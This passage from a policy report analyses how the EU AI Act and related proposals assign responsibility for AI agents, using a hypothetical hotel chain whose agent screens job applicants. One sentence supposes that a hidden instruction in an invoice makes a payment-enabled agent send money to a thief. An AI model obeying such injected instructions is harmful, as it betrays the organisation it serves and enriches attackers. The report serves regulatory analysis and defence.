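| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise those companies. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles described above.

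Other EU laws already apply to agents. Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers of agents have duties under data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act. EU equality law forbids discrimination in hiring, whether a person or a program screens the applicants.

### A hotel chain that screens applicants

Suppose a hotel chain receives 2,000 applications for 50 jobs. It subscribes to a general-purpose office agent from an AI company that also built the underlying model. The chain instructs the agent to score each applicant and connects it to another company's tool that extracts work histories from CVs. A recruiter then interviews the 100 highest-scoring applicants.

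The hiring system as a whole is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that ranks candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters may overrule it. Splitting the work between components does not change this, because the draft treats linked agents and tools as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A tool that only converts CVs to another format might be exempt by itself, but probably not when its output determines the scores.

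Identifying the provider is harder, because the answer depends on how the AI company presented its agent before the hotel chain bought it.

| How the AI company presents the agent | Provider of the hiring system | What the AI company owes |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses | The AI company | All the provider's duties |
| For a limited purpose, such as booking travel, with no rule against adapting it | The hotel chain | Documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing |
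| For a limited purpose, with a clear rule against turning it into a high-risk system | The hotel chain | No duty to help the chain comply |

In the first case, the agent is already high-risk when the chain buys it, so using it for hiring does not change its purpose. The AI company must manage the risks, test the system, design it for oversight and register it in an EU database. The chain has the deployer's duties under Article 26 and must tell applicants that it uses such a system. In the other two cases, the chain also has the provider's duties.

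The AI company cannot avoid the first case just by excluding a use in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the exclusion does not count if the company's advertising or examples promote that use. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The last case is the most awkward, because the hotel chain must show that the system is safe without any right to the AI company's information about it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider expressly ruled out such a change. This exception is fair to a company that never wanted its agent used for hiring, but it also gives the chain a good reason to choose a different product.

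Two other points remain unclear. If the agent was already high-risk, connecting the CV tool might count as a substantial modification and make the chain a provider after all. The answer depends partly on whether the AI company foresaw such connections in its original assessment. The chain might also become a provider by presenting the agent to applicants under its own brand, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The European Commission is preparing separate guidance on Article 25.

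In December 2026 none of the high-risk duties apply to the chain, but it must support its staff's knowledge of AI. It must also obey the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which could rule out software that analyses candidates' faces in video interviews. If the agent chats with applicants, they must be told that it is AI.

### Three criticisms of the Act

Suppose the CV tool cannot read one foreign date format. It loses some of the work history in 40 of the 2,000 CVs, so it is 98% accurate overall. If all 40 come from a group of 200 applicants who trained abroad, the tool fails for 20% of that group. The agent gives those 40 applicants low scores for lack of experience, and the recruiter never sees their applications.

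Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act regulates **technical artefacts**, meaning particular models and systems, although an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. The hotel example only partly supports this objection. Hiring is a high-risk use whatever software the chain chooses, and under the draft guidelines the agent and the CV tool would be assessed together. Providers also have to disclose how performance varies between relevant groups, which could reveal the problem that the 98% figure doesn't show.

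The objection is stronger if the chain also lets the agent pay suppliers. A hidden instruction in an invoice could then make the agent send money to a thief. This permission makes the agent more dangerous but adds no high-risk duties, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses. Article 15's accuracy requirement also fits agents poorly, because a ranking of 2,000 applicants, unlike a date, has no single correct answer.

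The best argument for the list is that companies can predict whether it includes them. A rule based on permissions would cover a lot of ordinary office software. The European Commission must also review the list every year and can add uses. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss laws in California and New York that place duties on large AI developers instead. Those laws avoid having to classify each system, but they would not cover the hotel chain or a small company that makes CV tools.

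Another criticism concerns the problem of **many hands**, where each party knows only part of what happened. The tool's maker understands how it reads dates, the AI company understands the agent, and the hotel chain sees a ranking. The rejected applicants know their own work histories but not their scores. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that make tools for agents often count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information. Providers must report serious incidents only where they can establish a causal link to the system, which is difficult when the evidence is split among several companies.

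The Act makes one provider responsible for the whole system, so that the others cannot simply blame one another. It also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. An applicant who was told that the system had counted only one year of experience could spot the mistake immediately. But this safeguard works only if applicants ask for an explanation and get a specific one.

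The remaining criticism is that **regulators lack capacity**. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, and their work extended well beyond agents. METR employed 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks. The pay gap is also large:

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
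| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, and sometimes more |

These figures from Gardhouse and colleagues make recruitment look difficult, although the comparison of staff numbers is rough. A regulator can also hire outside evaluators, and the AI Office has invited bids for work on testing agents' safety. The July amendment calls for "adequate" resources for the office but does not set a number. The EU is still better placed than the many countries with no independent AI oversight body.

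In the hotel example, even these resources would be split between two regulators. The AI Office would supervise the AI company, because that company built both the model and the agent, while a national authority would supervise the hotel chain as a deployer. If the national authority asked the AI Office to act, the office could take up to four months to say whether it would, and the chain could reject several more rounds of applicants in that time.

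### Liability, interruption and registration

Research ICT Africa, the South African policy institute where Orembo works, proposes starting from the harm. Rens and Haller (2025), in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, recommend making it possible to hold service providers liable for agents, because these providers are often best placed to pay compensation. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* places responsibility on developers and explicitly departs from risk classes like the EU's. In the hotel example, the AI company is both service provider and developer, but where these are different companies, the choice between them would decide whom a victim could sue.

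Rens and Haller also propose three technical requirements. Trace codes would help investigators link failures that share a cause. If 30 employers used the same faulty CV tool, a common code could connect complaints that each looked like an isolated mistake. Interruptibility would let someone stop an agent's action. Disclosing source code would help investigators find the cause of a fault. It would probably expose the date error, which is in ordinary software, but reveal little about why a language model preferred one applicant to another.

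Liability covers uses that nobody thought to list, such as the payments to suppliers, but it usually applies only after the harm has happened. Victims also have to know that something went wrong, and a rejected applicant may never suspect that a date format caused the rejection.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning responsibility before an agent acts. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. The agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. Revoking the registration would end the agent's authority, and organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

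The AI Act's database also registers high-risk systems, but it does not check individual actions. With the proposed architecture, the chain could block each rejection letter until a recruiter had signed it, and the registry would show who was responsible for the agent. But the agent had full authority to score applicants, so checking its authority would not reveal the date error. It is also much harder for software to apply a term such as "do not discriminate" than to detect a missing signature.

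Blycha and colleagues argue that existing legal processes are too slow and too disconnected from digital systems to attribute agents' actions properly. Some of the cases they cite suggest that courts can assign responsibility. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. Both defendants were easy to identify, though. Registration would help more when an agent's owner is unknown, but only if the owner had registered the agent, which a criminal probably would not do. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and testing it in practice as an open question.

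### How law might make agents safer

European Union law affects agents most directly through incentives. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a national authority can inspect 200 firms a year out of the 20,000 that use hiring agents. Each firm then has a 1% chance of being inspected in a given year. Even if every inspection found a breach and led to a €15 million fine, the expected cost would be €150,000 a year. A firm that would have to spend €200,000 a year on compliance could save money by ignoring the law. Damage to its reputation or customers who insist on compliance might change that calculation.

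Law can also compel a company to disclose evidence it would prefer to keep private. Authorities enforcing the AI Act can demand documentation and data, and in some circumstances source code. In November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, including in the Hugging Face incident. The court has not ruled on these allegations, but the case could reveal internal records about the decisions to continue, which METR's agreed scope excluded.

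The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue for **compensation**. The rejected applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those on equality or data protection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require victims to prove negligence. Victims can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or a lost job opportunity alone.

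Authorities also gain the power to order a provider to withdraw a system, or to ask other companies to cut off access to it. For a general-purpose agent, this could also cut off thousands of customers whose use is harmless. But the hotel chain could pause only its own screening, and the pause would do little harm if the chain had not yet sent the rejections.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so nobody can show that they make agents safer. Experience with a similar law is discouraging. New York City has required annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether it covered their tools. The AI Act also relies on companies to classify their own systems, although authorities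 can challenge the result.

Evidence from workplace safety is more encouraging. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian firms that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections with similar firms that it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspectors can see a missing guard on a machine more easily than a bias in a ranking, so the result may not carry over to agents. But it suggests that enforcement can reduce harm, which makes the shortage of qualified staff more worrying.

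European regulators could run a similar experiment after December 2027. They could inspect a random sample of employers that use hiring agents, then send inspected and uninspected employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the date format. A smaller gap in interview invitations between the two versions at the inspected employers would be direct evidence that enforcement had made the agents fairer.
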